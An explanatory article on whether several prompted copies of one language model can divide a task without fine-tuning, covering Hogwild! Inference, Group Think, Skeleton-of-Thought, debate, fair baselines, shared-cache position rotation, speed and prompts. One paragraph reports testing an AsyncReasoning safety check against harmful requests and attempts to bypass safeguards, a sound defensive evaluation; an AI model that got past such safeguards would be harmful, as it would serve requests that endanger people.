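# Whether prompted language model instances can split and share a task without fine-tuning

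## What counts as coordination without training, and how it is tested

Prompted coordination means running several copies of one language model on a single problem and instructing them in text to share the work, without retraining the model to do so. The aim is to get an answer sooner than one copy would give it, or a better answer in the same time. Whether this works is harder to establish than it looks, because several copies also do more computing than one.

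A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, based on the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A prompt is the text the model is given to continue, and prompting means steering the model only through that text. Fine-tuning is further training, which changes the weights. An instance is one running copy of the model. All copies have the same weights, but each has its own text. An instance that shares a task with others is a worker, or an agent if it also uses tools and files.

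Much of the work on this subject uses reasoning models. Earlier models wrote out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", when a prompt asked for them. Developers have since trained models to write these steps before answering, without being asked (Hsu, Buffelli and colleagues, 2025, *Group Think*). On a hard problem the steps can run to thousands of tokens, which is enough work to be worth dividing among instances.

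Two workers, A and B, could share the task of counting the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by 3 or by 5. There are 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5, but the 66 multiples of 15 belong to both groups, so the answer is 333 + 200 − 66 = 467. Any current model can solve this alone, but the problem is useful here because it has parts, and the obvious split, in which A counts the multiples of 3 and B counts the multiples of 5, leaves nobody to count the multiples of 15.

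Before A writes anything, the model processes the prompt and stores two sets of numbers, keys and values, for every token in it. This store, the KV cache, lets the model write each new token without processing the whole text again. *Skeleton-of-Thought* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes filling the cache from the writing that follows, which takes most of the time. During writing, the hardware spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, and one fetch can serve both A and B. Two workers therefore write nearly twice as many tokens in the same time, as long as the machine is not already full of other requests. B's tokens still require computation, and they cost money where a provider charges by the token.

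### Coordination as behaviour

Normally one worker cannot read what another has written. Some systems let workers read each other's unfinished text through a shared cache, and others pass messages and files between them. But access alone is a weak criterion for coordination. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a method for evaluating multi-agent systems, counts a system as communicating once any model call reads another worker's output, and notes that the call may ignore what it reads. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case, with a planner, an executor and a critic all running on one small model. The critic issued 163 corrections over the test tasks and, by the paper's measure, never changed the executor's decision.

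A better criterion is what the workers write after they have read each other's text, which can be judged without a view about what goes on inside the model. A transcript can show four kinds of behaviour. First, worker A announces that it will count the multiples of 3 and leave the multiples of 5 to worker B. Second, B counts the multiples of 5 and does not also start on the multiples of 3. Third, A uses B's figure of 200 without recounting. Fourth, if B is about to count the multiples of 15 when the answer, 66, appears in A's text, B drops that step and moves on to the sum.

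Models can coordinate in this way without being fine-tuned to do so. In *Hogwild! Inference*, Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues (2025) observed workers making plans, revising them when they failed, pointing out each other's errors and using each other's observations. Their models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2025 and are weak by the standards of late 2026. The workers were least reliable at dropping work that another worker had already finished. They often continued their own text until they were prompted with an inserted question about whether the work was redundant, and even then they noticed the overlap often but not always.

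A cooperative transcript can still end in a late or wrong answer, so evidence of these behaviours does not settle whether they help.

### The fixed schemes

The first methods for running a model several times on one problem required no coordination between the runs. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, in which each run solves the whole problem alone and a majority vote picks the answer. The method uses few-shot prompting, with worked examples in the prompt, and changes no weights. With 40 runs of Google's PaLM-540B, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The vote works because wrong chains of reasoning tend to reach different answers, while right ones tend to reach the same one. It needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers, and it does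 not divide the work between runs.

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests debate, in which each copy of ChatGPT answers alone, then reads the other copies' answers and is asked to update its own. In one example, two copies add up the gems in a chest. One starts with the correct answer, 595. The other starts with 225, moves to 560 after reading the first copy's answer, and reaches 595 after a second reading. With three copies and two rounds, debate scored 81.8% on arithmetic, against 69.0% for a majority vote and 67.0% for a single copy. On GSM8K the scores were 85%, 81% and 77%, but the margins of error for debate and voting overlap. Debate also took more computation, since every copy wrote at least twice and read the others' text. It does not split the task, because every copy works on the whole problem.

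Skeleton-of-Thought divides the work by having the model first write an outline of three to ten points, a few words each. Separate calls then expand all the points in parallel, and a program joins the results. Ning and colleagues tried it on 12 models and got answers more than twice as fast on eight of them. Quality was maintained on general-knowledge questions, whose points can be written independently, but fell on mathematics and coding, where later steps depend on the details of earlier ones.

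In the counting problem, the outline might well have two points, multiples of 3 and multiples of 5. The workers return 333 and 200, and the program combines them to get 533. The plan counted 66 numbers twice, but neither worker can detect this because neither sees the other's part, and the scheme has no step for adding the missing correction. A plan can also be correct but badly balanced. If A divides 1,000 by 3 and finishes in one line while B lists all 200 multiples of 5, the elapsed time is B's time, and A's place on the machine sits idle. Ning and colleagues found a version of this problem with StableVicuna-13B, which did not follow the instruction to be brief. Its longest point was often as long as a whole ordinary answer, so the method could not speed it up much.

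Rodionov and colleagues let workers plan as they go because of these two failures. Skeleton-of-Thought produces a preassigned team, whose subtasks are handed out before work starts. In a self-coordinating team, the workers decide who does what while they work, and can change the division later. This flexibility takes extra tokens for reading and replanning.

### Three comparisons

Suppose that A and B write 1,000 tokens each and do well. The obvious baselines are one worker that writes 1,000 tokens, one worker that writes 2,000, and two workers that write 1,000 each without seeing each other's output. People have drawn quite different conclusions about teams depending on which baseline they chose.

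One worker with 1,000 tokens has the same *sequential budget* as a team of two with 1,000 tokens each. The sequential budget is the number of tokens a worker may write one after another. Hsu and colleagues use it as a stand-in for elapsed time, reasoning that the delay is largely proportional to the longest text any one worker writes. A team that wins under this measure gives a better answer for the same wait, which is useful if the hardware is available. The win does not show that the workers helped each other, because the team wrote twice as much. Rodionov and colleagues saw this problem in a warm-up test with sets of five school mathematics questions. Two workers that could not see each other's text also beat the lone worker, which they attributed to having two attempts at each problem.

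Some of the published success of teams may come from extra attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined the tables of nine studies, five of which compared teams both with a single run and with several independent runs. Of 123 team results that beat the single run, 53 were no longer ahead once the baseline had several runs. Figures that Choi and colleagues published in 2025, averaged over 14 pairings of model and benchmark, give a clear example. Debate among five copies scored 71.5%, which was 4.5 points above a single run (67.0%) but about three points below a vote among five independent copies (74.7%). The vote used only the debaters' own first-round answers, so it also took less compute. Six of the nine studies set out as sceptical audits, so the tally does not show how often teams succeed in general.

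One worker with 2,000 tokens has the same *total token budget*, which stands in for cost. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, made this comparison on questions that require chaining several facts, counting only the tokens spent on reasoning. They also give a theoretical reason to expect the lone worker to do well. Let C be everything the lone worker has in view, M the messages that a team makes out of C, and Y the correct answer. Then

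I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary cannot contain more about the answer than the text it summarises. The inequality assumes that the lone worker makes perfect use of C, and models use long or cluttered text imperfectly, so a team can catch up there. In the experiments, with Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama and Gemini 2.5, the single worker was the best system or statistically level with the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens. All five team designs were fixed schemes, however, so the result bears only indirectly on workers that organise themselves.

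A tie at equal total tokens can still be a good result for a team, because the lone worker has to write its 2,000 tokens in sequence and takes about twice as long. Even a small loss may be acceptable when speed matters.

Equal totals are also hard to arrange. Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's visible reasoning in a single call levelled off well below the budget they had requested, while teams, which make several calls, produced more of it. Researchers also have to choose what to count. Dylan and colleagues object to giving a team and a single agent the same number of attempts at a task, because a planner, an executor and a critic make two or three model calls for each action where a lone agent makes one. They instead fixed the number of calls available for improving the prompts. The team then succeeded on 76.9% of 134 simulated household tasks and the single agent on 75.4%, a difference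 that chance could easily explain, and the team still used 32.2 calls per task against 18.0. The model had only 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might get more out of a planner, but matching attempts would give the team extra calls whatever the model.

Workers that cannot see each other are a case of *independent sampling*, and comparing a team with them comes closest to isolating the effect of communication. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) gave every agent the same allowance and compared a team of k agents with the best result from k separate ones. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents completed a game in 8.0% of trials, compared with 2.2% for the best of five separate agents. Communication changed the outcome, but the teams used nearly twice as many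 output tokens despite the equal allowances, so this comparison alone doesn't show whether they would still do better with equal token use.

For debate there is a formula for the number of separate attempts that would cost the same. If K workers debate for T rounds, each reading only the others' latest messages, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi puts it at

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r,

where r is the share of a single attempt's tokens that the model writes, the rest being the prompt. For A and B with two rounds and r = ½, k is 4 + 1 = 5. The fair opponent for that debate is five separate attempts, where a comparison by headcount would allow two. In his own experiment, five copies debating for three rounds used as many tokens as about 22 separate answers. He also proposes a rule that is easy to apply. To rule out a gain from communication, it is enough that separate workers did as well while using no more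 than the team. To claim a gain, the team must beat separate workers that used at least as much.

The way the separate answers are combined also matters. A vote discards a correct answer that only one worker found. Taking the best of k answers keeps it, but requires a way to recognise a correct answer, such as a game's own scoring. A team may also outperform separate workers for reasons that have little to do with what its messages contain. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced the messages in a debate with messages about other questions, the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.0% on a multiple-choice test, compared with 56.7% with the real messages.

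Whether agents have new information to share can explain why the results from question answering are negative and those from games are positive. If every agent has the same prompt and no outside source of information, messages cannot add any information about the answer. B's figure of 200, for example, only saves A from calculating it. An agent that tries a move in an unfamiliar game learns something that was in nobody's prompt, and it can tell the others.

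### What "without fine-tuning" covers

Rodionov and colleagues describe their models as working together "out of the box, without additional fine-tuning", and Hsu and colleagues stress that theirs had no explicit training for the method. Yandex Research's *The KV cache as an agent runtime* likewise describes modern reasoning models as coordinating "without having been trained as multi-agent models". These statements are clear in the narrow sense that nobody changed the weights to make the workers cooperate under the protocol being tested. By contrast, *General learned delegation by clones* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to teach a model to hand subtasks to copies of itself. Searching for better prompts, as Dylan and colleagues did, still counts as "without fine-tuning", though it is a kind of optimisation.

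These experiments do not support the much stronger claim that the model had never encountered teamwork in training. Training text from the internet very likely includes people dividing up work in writing. Du and colleagues found their copies of ChatGPT rather "agreeable" in debate and suspected that later training on instructions or human feedback was the cause.

It is more doubtful that recent commercial models coordinate without training. OpenAI offers a built-in feature that lets its GPT-5.6 models and several later ones, up to GPT-6.2 Astra, start subagents and coordinate them in parallel. The company's description of the feature does not establish that it trained the models for this, but it would be surprising if it had not. Anthropic says it trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 on large and diverse datasets, followed by "substantial post-training", but outsiders cannot tell from this how much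 of the training involved teamwork. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the developers of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 disclosed that they had trained an orchestrator, a model that directs others, to start up to 100 subagents.

The doubt is stronger for some results than for others. Messages, task lists and shared files are ordinary office tools, and a 2026 model may have had a lot of practice with them. Reading another worker's sentence while it is still being written is much more unusual. The 2025 models are unlikely to have done it in training, so their results come closer to showing what prompting can do by itself.

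## How one worker reads another's unfinished text

Two workers that write at the same time cannot simply share one text, because a model adds each new token at the end and each worker needs its own text to come last. Hogwild! Inference stores one copy of everything the workers write and arranges it differently for each worker. Rodionov and colleagues released the method in April 2025 and presented it at the NeurIPS conference that year.

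The two workers, Alice and Bob, run on the same weights. Their KV cache consists of three blocks: a common block with the prompt, a block for Alice's tokens and a block for Bob's. Each worker reads the prompt, then the other's block, then its own, so it continues its own text with the other's work earlier in the context. In a team of three, each worker reads the prompt, then the other two workers' blocks, then its own.

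Each forward pass, a run through all the model's layers, adds one token to each worker's block. The keys and values of new tokens enter the blocks immediately, so Alice can use Bob's latest token before the model has finished processing it. But Alice cannot read the token Bob is choosing in that same pass. In the counting problem, both could start by offering to count the multiples of 3, and neither could react to the clash until a few tokens later.

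### Rotating the query

Bob's first token has one position in Bob's view and another in Alice's, and its distance from Alice's newest token changes with every pass. The model could re-encode Bob's tokens at the positions where Alice reads them, but the computation this takes grows quickly with the number of workers. With n workers, each pass produces n new tokens, the model has to re-encode each of them for n views, and each re-encoded token attends to up to n additional tokens. Rodionov and colleagues put the growth at n³, so four workers would need about eight times as much of this computation as two.

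The method for avoiding this depends on how a model represents position. When the model processes a token, each attention layer computes three lists of numbers from it: a query, a key and a value. The layer then takes the dot product of the token's query with the key of every token it can read, multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. For a query q and a key k of length d, the score is q · k / √d, and the softmax function turns all the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The higher a token's score, the more its value contributes to the output.

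This calculation does not depend on the order of the tokens, so without further information a model would treat its text as an unordered set. Most current models supply the order through rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which change the queries and keys but not the values. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point on a plane. For a token at position i, it rotates pair ℓ about the origin by the angle i·θ_ℓ, where θ_ℓ is a fixed speed for that pair. The speeds differ between pairs, so different parts of the vector respond to distance on different scales. *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) plots this effect.

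If a query and a key turn by the same angle, their dot product does not change. Only the difference between their positions matters. Write ρ(x, i) for the vector x rotated to position i. Then, for a query at position i and a key at position j,

ρ(q, i) · ρ(k, j) = ρ(q, i − j) · k.

If a pair of coordinates turns by one degree per position, a query at position 150 turns by 150 degrees and a key at position 120 turns by 120 degrees, which leaves 30 degrees between them. Leaving the key unrotated and turning the query by 30 degrees gives the same score.

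Hogwild! stores every key at its position within its own block, counting from zero. Suppose that a block starts at position s in a worker's view. Key number m in that block then stands at position s + m, and the identity becomes

ρ(q, i) · ρ(k, s + m) = ρ(q, i − s) · ρ(k, m).

The key on the right is exactly the cached key, so rotating the query once, by i − s, puts the whole block in the correct position, whatever its length.

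Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens, Alice has written 30 and Bob has written 20. In Alice's view, the prompt occupies positions 0 to 99, Bob's block 100 to 119 and Alice's own block 120 to 149. In Bob's view, Alice's block comes right after the prompt, at 100 to 129, and Bob's own block occupies 130 to 149. Each worker's next query is at position 150.

| Query | Rotation for the prompt | Rotation for Alice's block | Rotation for Bob's block |
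|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, at position 150 | 150 − 0 = 150 | 150 − 120 = 30 | 150 − 100 = 50 |
| Bob, at position 150 | 150 − 0 = 150 | 150 − 100 = 50 | 150 − 130 = 20 |

Any token can be used to check this. For example, Bob's tenth token is number 9 in Bob's block, so it is at position 109 in Alice's view, 41 places before Alice's query. The rotation gives the same distance, 50 − 9 = 41. The figures differ slightly in the running system because the new tokens enter their blocks before the comparison.

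With n workers and n + 1 blocks, each attention layer needs n(n + 1) query rotations per pass, or six for two workers and 20 for four. This number does not grow with the length of the text. The April 2025 version instead rotated the stored blocks and built a rearranged copy of the cache for each worker, one layer at a time. Rotating the queries avoids these copies.

The same bookkeeping lets the software reconstruct a session. Rodionov and colleagues propose recording each query's distance to each block and the block's length. For n workers over t passes, this takes 2tn(n + 1) integers, or 12,000 for two workers over 1,000 passes. If a cache were lost, for example after a hardware fault, a server could rebuild it from this record and the text in one parallel computation.

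Rotation corrects the apparent positions of Bob's tokens, but not what the model computed when it processed them. The model processed them in Bob's view, where Alice's block came before Bob's and was perhaps only half as long as it is now. Alice therefore reads the results in an arrangement that didn't exist when the model computed them. Re-encoding would remove this mismatch. But if Alice and Bob have used each other's results in mid-sentence and the software re-encodes their paragraphs one after the other, the model has to process the first paragraph without the text from the second that its writer used. Rodionov and colleagues ran a version with re-encoding to find out whether rotation is an acceptable substitute. They plot the result without discussing it, so their stronger evidence for rotation is that the workers coordinate at all under it.

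### Arranging the blocks

The contiguous layout described so far keeps each worker's text in one unbroken block. Rodionov and colleagues compare it to a shared document in Google Docs. One drawback is that all of Alice's own text lies between Bob's newest token and her next one. Once Alice has written 5,000 tokens, whatever Bob is writing appears about 5,000 tokens back.

The interleaved layout works more like a group chat. A worker writes in private until it finishes a step, usually a paragraph that ends with a full sentence and a blank line. (A blank line inside a code block or after a colon does not count.) The software then moves the step's keys and values to the end of a shared history, and the worker starts the next step with an empty block. Workers do not wait for each other, so the history before a worker's current paragraph can grow while it is writing. Other workers' recent paragraphs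 stay close to its own, but it cannot read them until they are complete.

In the combined layout, finished steps go into the shared history, and workers can read each other's current paragraphs as they are written. Alice's context contains the prompt, the history, Bob's unfinished paragraph and Alice's own, in that order. Rodionov and colleagues use this layout for their main experiments and treat the other two as versions of it with one part removed.

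They compared all three with QwQ-32B on 512 mathematics problems from LIMO, most of which take thousands of tokens to solve. The table gives the sequential budget in forward passes.

| Layout | What a worker reads of another's text | Correct after 1,024 passes | After 4,096 | After 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contiguous | All of it, in one block | 31.4% | 68.2% | 83.8% |
| Interleaved | Finished steps only | 11.9% | 67.0% | 88.7% |
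| Combined | Finished steps and the current one | 29.7% | 72.3% | 89.1% |

With 512 problems, a difference of one or two points could be chance, so the combined layout roughly ties with the contiguous one at the smallest budget and the interleaved one at the largest. Hiding unfinished paragraphs has a clearer effect at 1,024 passes, where it lowers the score by almost 18 points, but it makes almost no difference at 8,192. Rodionov and colleagues think that workers who see only finished steps need longer to agree on a plan. In the counting problem, Alice and Bob could each write a whole paragraph proposing to take the multiples of 3 before either saw the other's proposal. With a larger budget, they can waste a paragraph and still have enough passes left to solve the problem.

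The contiguous layout starts well but falls more than five points behind at 8,192 passes. Rodionov and colleagues suspect that workers find it harder to notice and react to each other once each has written thousands of tokens. This fits the growing distance between a worker and its partner's latest words, but the experiment does not test it directly, because the combined layout changes the order of the text as well as the distance. When the researchers stopped regularly asking the workers about redundant work, accuracy for a given budget fell, so the cache is only part of what makes the method work.

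In every layout, all the workers' text has to fit into one context window, and six workers fill it six times as fast as one. Rodionov and colleagues found that six workers did better than smaller teams at small budgets but levelled off at a somewhat lower accuracy. They suspect that the combined text outgrew the length QwQ-32B was trained for, though they do not rule out the tasks or the prompt as the cause.

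### Reserved positions in Group Think

A month after Hogwild!, Hsu and colleagues published Group Think, which also lets workers read each other's unfinished sentences. Each worker's next token depends on the prompt and on everything that all the workers have written so far. Group Think reserves a fixed range of positions for each worker to fill as it writes, whereas Hogwild! moves the blocks as they grow. Hsu and colleagues describe two ways to run Group Think.

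One method is for a phone or personal computer that handles a single request at a time. Several workers can share one fetch of the weights, so the machine can run N of them side by side in little more time than one. Each worker can write up to K tokens. For each worker, the first K(N − 1) positions after the prompt are reserved for the other workers' text, and its own kth token goes at position K(N − 1) + k, counting from the end of the prompt. With two workers, 50 tokens each and a 100-token prompt, the other worker's text starts at position 101 and the worker's own at 151. When both have written 20 tokens, positions 121 to 150 are still empty, and a mask makes the attention layers skip them.

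The other version is for data centres, where a server processes requests from many users together and cannot easily handle one request differently. In this version, all the workers share a single sequence. Hsu and colleagues give an example in which the prompt ends at position 100. The first worker has a ten-token heading at positions 101 to 110 and text at 111 to 160. The second worker has a heading at 161 to 170 and text at 171 to 220. The server generates token 111, then 171, then 112, then 172, and adds them to the cache in that order. A normal model lets each new token attend to everything already in the cache, so both workers can read each other's text without any change to the attention software, and the server can process the request in the same batch as ordinary ones.

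This simplicity has a drawback, since the second worker's first token lies 60 positions ahead of the first worker's. In ordinary training, a model only reads backwards, so its queries never meet a key at a later position, which would be a negative distance. In *LaneRoPE*, a study from Qualcomm, Cesa, Hehn and colleagues (2026) identify these negative distances as a weakness of Group Think. They suspect that the pairs of numbers that turn slowly are affected most, because a slow pair covers only part of a full circle over the length of a training text, and a negative distance turns it to angles it has hardly ever taken. Hogwild! avoids negative distances by always placing each worker's own block last, but it needs custom attention software.

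Cesa and colleagues' own measurements only partly support this explanation. They used Group Think's positions in two small models without further training, and scored a majority vote over four answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The model with 7 billion parameters scored 85.0%, close to the 86.3% it reached with ordinary separate runs, although many of its texts were corrupted and did not count in the vote. The model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 79.2% to 43.7%. When they damped the slow rotations in the larger model, again without training, it scored 84.3%, so the remedy their explanation suggests did not help by itself. With the official Hogwild! software, the larger model scored 70.4% and the smaller one 58.6%. Cesa and colleagues do not conclude that Hogwild! is ineffective, because they used different models from the original tests and its wordy answers may have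 reached their limit of 4,096 tokens.

### Speed

Rodionov and colleagues timed Hogwild! with QwQ-32B on an Nvidia L40S, a data-centre graphics card. The table gives the time one, two and four workers took to write 8,192 tokens between them. Dividing each time by the number of tokens per worker gives the approximate time for one pass.

| Workers | Tokens per worker | Total time | Time per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
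| 1 | 8,192 | 416.7 s | 50.9 ms |
| 2 | 4,096 | 228.0 s | 55.7 ms |
| 4 | 2,048 | 120.7 s | 58.9 ms |

Two workers write 1.8 times as fast as one, and four write 3.5 times as fast. The speedups fall short of 2 and 4 because each pass takes about 9% longer with two workers and 16% longer with four. Rodionov and colleagues also report a setup time of 1.9 milliseconds for two workers and 3.9 for four, which is small compared with the more than 50 milliseconds a pass takes.

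The overhead is low partly because shared reading takes no more work than ordinary reading of the same amount of text. Leaving the prompt aside, four workers that write 2,048 tokens each make about as many query-key comparisons as one worker that writes 8,192, since every new token is compared with everything before it. Four isolated workers would need only about a quarter as many, but for text of this length, attention takes little time compared with fetching the weights. The software also has to keep the card's processors equally busy. A long prompt and a short paragraph make very unequal blocks, so Hogwild! gives each processor the same number of stored tokens, regardless of block boundaries.

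Cesa and colleagues found a similarly small slowdown with their own method, which also lets workers read each other's text and runs on standard attention software. On an A100 card, a batch of eight texts of 8,192 tokens each took 328 seconds without shared reading and 347 seconds when workers read each other's text in groups of four. The slowdown was no smaller with groups of one, so they attribute it to their code for preparing the input rather than to the extra reading.

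These times measure how fast the workers write, and a team can write quickly without solving a problem sooner. They come from optimised software that Rodionov and colleagues developed alongside their other experiments. Most of the accuracy tests ran on an earlier, slower version that left the cards underused. The tests on the two largest models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-R1, used less than 20% of the cards' capacity. This is one reason to read the accuracy results by tokens or passes rather than by elapsed time.

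### What shared reading requires

Hogwild! requires control of the program that runs the model. Customers who use a commercial model over the internet can only send and receive text, so they cannot rearrange the provider's cache. The provider can, as can anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights. The data-centre version of Group Think requires less control, but the user must still choose the position of every token, which ordinary commercial interfaces do not allow.

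The workers also need identical weights, because keys and values are intermediate results of one particular network and another network's queries would not match them. A large model that plans and a small one that carries out the plan therefore cannot share a cache of this kind. Different models can still work together by exchanging text, but each then has to process the other's words from the beginning.

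RoPE is convenient but not essential. Some models represent position by subtracting a penalty that grows with distance from the attention score (a scheme called ALiBi), and the software can recalculate that penalty for each view. In models without explicit position information, the blocks need no adjustment. Rodionov and colleagues expect that minor code changes would also support models that read only a window of recent text or that store keys and values in compressed form.

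Yandex Research lists batching, memory management and models with hybrid architectures among the complications of turning the research prototype into a busy service. It is working on a version for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. In principle, the workers could be spread over several cards, with each card keeping its own workers' tokens and sending their rotated queries to the others. The cards would have to exchange data in every layer of every pass, and doing so efficiently would require new software that overlaps communication with computation.

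### Thinking and answering at the same time

The same technique can divide a task by function. A reasoning model may think privately for minutes before the user sees the first word of its answer. In *Asynchronous Reasoning*, Yakushev, Babina and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on Hogwild!, let one stream think while a second writes the answer. Their method, AsyncReasoning, again uses one set of weights and no further training. The two streams' roles are assigned in advance.

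The writer reads the prompt, the thoughts so far and then its own text, as if the thinking were already over. The thinker reads the prompt, the answer so far and then its own thoughts, as if the answer belonged to an earlier turn of the conversation. With T tokens of thought and W tokens of answer, the writer's query needs a rotation of T + W − 1 for the thoughts and W − 1 for its own text. For 300 tokens of thought and 40 of answer, these rotations are 339 and 39. The thinker's query needs the same T + W − 1 for the answer and T − 1 for its own thoughts. The rotations for both workers match those in the example with Alice and Bob, except that 1 is subtracted because T and W already include the token that the model is processing.

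If the writer gets ahead of the thinker, it has nothing reliable to write. After every paragraph of thought, or every 20 tokens if that comes sooner, the software inserts a question about whether the current thoughts are enough for the next paragraph or formula. It compares the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the next token. If "no" is more likely, the writer pauses until a later check favours "yes". The software then hides the question from the thinker so that it does not disturb the reasoning. When Yakushev and colleagues reversed the question, so that "yes" meant a pause, the model paused more often, which suggests that it generally leans towards "yes".

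Delay here means the total time a listener would hear silence while a speech program read the answer aloud. On MATH-500, Qwen3-32B solved 94% of the problems with normal thinking, with a delay of 650 seconds. Without thinking, it solved 84%, with a delay of under two seconds. With AsyncReasoning, it also solved 94%, but the delay was 102 seconds and the first word came after about four seconds. On the harder AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the same model's score fell from 53% with normal thinking to 49% with AsyncReasoning, while the delay dropped from 1,915 seconds to 486. The score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B fell from 77% to 66%.

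Asking more often can add delay without improving accuracy, because every question takes computing time. With a question every five tokens, the delay on MATH-500 rose to 170 seconds and accuracy stayed the same. With one every 100 tokens, the delay was 88 seconds, but accuracy fell by about two points.

Very small models often misjudge when to pause. With Qwen3-0.6B, the writer gave a wrong answer before the thinker had got far enough in 31% of cases, and in another 6% it stalled, waiting so long that it never answered. Yakushev and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter model never answered prematurely and stalled in only 0.6% of cases. These errors do not explain every loss. Qwen3-1.7B scored 69% with AsyncReasoning and 75% with no thinking, although premature answers and stalls together made up only about 5% of its cases.

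The thinker can also act as a safety check on the writer. Yakushev and colleagues told the thinker to decide first whether a request was safe, and tested Qwen3-32B on 200 harmful requests and attempts to bypass its safeguards. The share that succeeded fell from 10% to 0.5%. The same instruction with ordinary thinking reduced the share to zero, but the typical delay was 45 seconds instead of 35.

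## What the workers are told and how they divide a problem

A shared cache lets Bob see Alice's text, but Bob can still work as if he were alone. Rodionov and colleagues point out that a model may be able to reason about cooperating but not cooperate unless instructed to. They chose to prompt the model rather than train it to cooperate because a prompt is easier to transfer to new models and tasks.

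### The Hogwild! prompt

The prompt first names the workers Alice and Bob and asks them to solve the problem together. The software labels each step with its writer's name and a number. Since the same weights produce both workers' text, these labels are probably the easiest way for a worker to tell its own steps from its partner's.

The next part explains the cache layout, in which headings separate the finished steps, the partner's current step and the worker's own step. It also warns that the partner's step will keep growing. A model needs this explanation because earlier sentences in an ordinary text do not get longer while it writes later ones.

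The workers then get suggestions for how to cooperate. They can take different parts of the problem, check each other's results, try different approaches or find some other way. Rodionov and colleagues deliberately leave the choice open. In the counting problem, Alice and Bob would have to work out a split themselves and remember the multiples of 15.

In the last part, workers are told to switch to another task at once if they are repeating what their partner has done or is doing. The prompt includes a sample phrase in which Alice remarks that she has done the same thing as Bob. The software also periodically inserts a question about redundant work.

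The prompt isn't specific to mathematics, and Rodionov and colleagues used the same one for programming problems. To test whether the instructions alone improve a model's answers, they gave the prompt to a single worker. Its accuracy was about the same as in an ordinary run, and slightly worse at small budgets, so the prompt helps only when the worker has a partner. The model also has to be capable enough, since Qwen3-1.7B and, to a lesser extent, Qwen3-4B got distracted from the problem.

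The Group Think prompt is shorter. Hsu and colleagues tell the workers, called Thinker 1, Thinker 2 and so on, that the problem counts as solved once they can work out the answer collectively, even if each has only part of it. Each worker is told to take the others' progress into account, to write nothing redundant, and not to summarise what the others have written, because that uses too many tokens. The prompt includes no suggestions for dividing the work and no rule for what to do after a clash.

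### Instructions or examples

Both prompts are zero-shot, because neither contains a worked example. The sample phrase in the Hogwild! prompt comes close, but it doesn't include a problem, a division of work or a result.

The first version of the Hogwild! paper, from April 2025, describes a different prompt that included excerpts of workers cooperating, such as one in which a worker notices that a partner's recent progress has made its task redundant. The accuracy figures for the three cache layouts come from that version, so they are not strictly zero-shot results. In later tests, Rodionov and colleagues varied the layout, the inserted question and the number of workers, but not the excerpts, so it is unclear whether the excerpts helped.

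*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests this more directly, using small games where agents must coordinate with partners they do not know. One prompt stated the principles of successful coordination. Another contained demonstrations from three other games, each with a description of the game and a hand-written record of ideal play. In one demonstration, two players meet on a bridge that collapses unless one retreats. Only the stated principles led to reliable coordination between all pairs of agents. The demonstrations did substantially worse, although one came from a game with nearly the same payoffs as the test game. The sample was too small to show whether the demonstrations helped at all.

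An agent that reads demonstrations has to work out the principle before applying it elsewhere, while written instructions state it outright. This may be why the zero-shot prompts of Hogwild! and Group Think work as well as they do. But the games are very different from a long mathematics problem, and examples of teamwork on the same kind of problem might do better than examples from another game.

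### How workers split a list

Hsu and colleagues asked five workers, all running on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, to list 100 boys' names. The prompt did not mention categories, but the workers chose some within roughly the first hundred tokens each wrote. Thinker 2 took ancient Greek and Roman names and historical figures. Thinker 4 proposed names of Arabic, Hebrew and African origin to complement the other lists, and Thinker 5 settled on Chinese, Japanese and Korean names.

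The workers did not divide the task cleanly. Thinker 1 had announced names of English origin, and Thinker 3 chose names from English-speaking countries. Thinker 4 soon listed Atticus and Caius, Roman names that belonged in Thinker 2's category, and Thinker 1 wrote Kaius at about the same time as Thinker 4 wrote Caius. Such lapses matter little in a list, because at worst they produce an occasional duplicate.

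Workers divided other lists in similar ways. They sorted countries by continent or first letter, athletes by sport and HTML tags by purpose. But lists are about the easiest kind of work to share, because almost any division works and no part depends on another.

### How workers split a mathematics problem

In mathematics, the parts may not be visible at the start. One Hogwild! transcript from the April 2025 version concerns 350 numbers, each of them 1, 2, 3 or 4. Their sum is 513, the sum of their fourth powers is 4,745, and the workers have to find the smallest possible sum of their squares. Alice and Bob began by setting up the same equations, and both of them derived

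5c + 21d = 195,

where c is the number of 3s and d the number of 4s. Only two pairs of whole numbers fit, c = 39 with d = 0 and c = 18 with d = 5. At this point Bob wrote that Alice was handling the first case and took the second. Alice's case gave 917 and Bob's gave 905, which is the answer.

These two cases came out of the algebra, so an outline written in advance could hardly have included them. The transcript supports the argument for letting workers plan as they go. But the workers divided the task only after both had done most of the algebra separately, and even after the split, Alice announced a plan to compute both cases.

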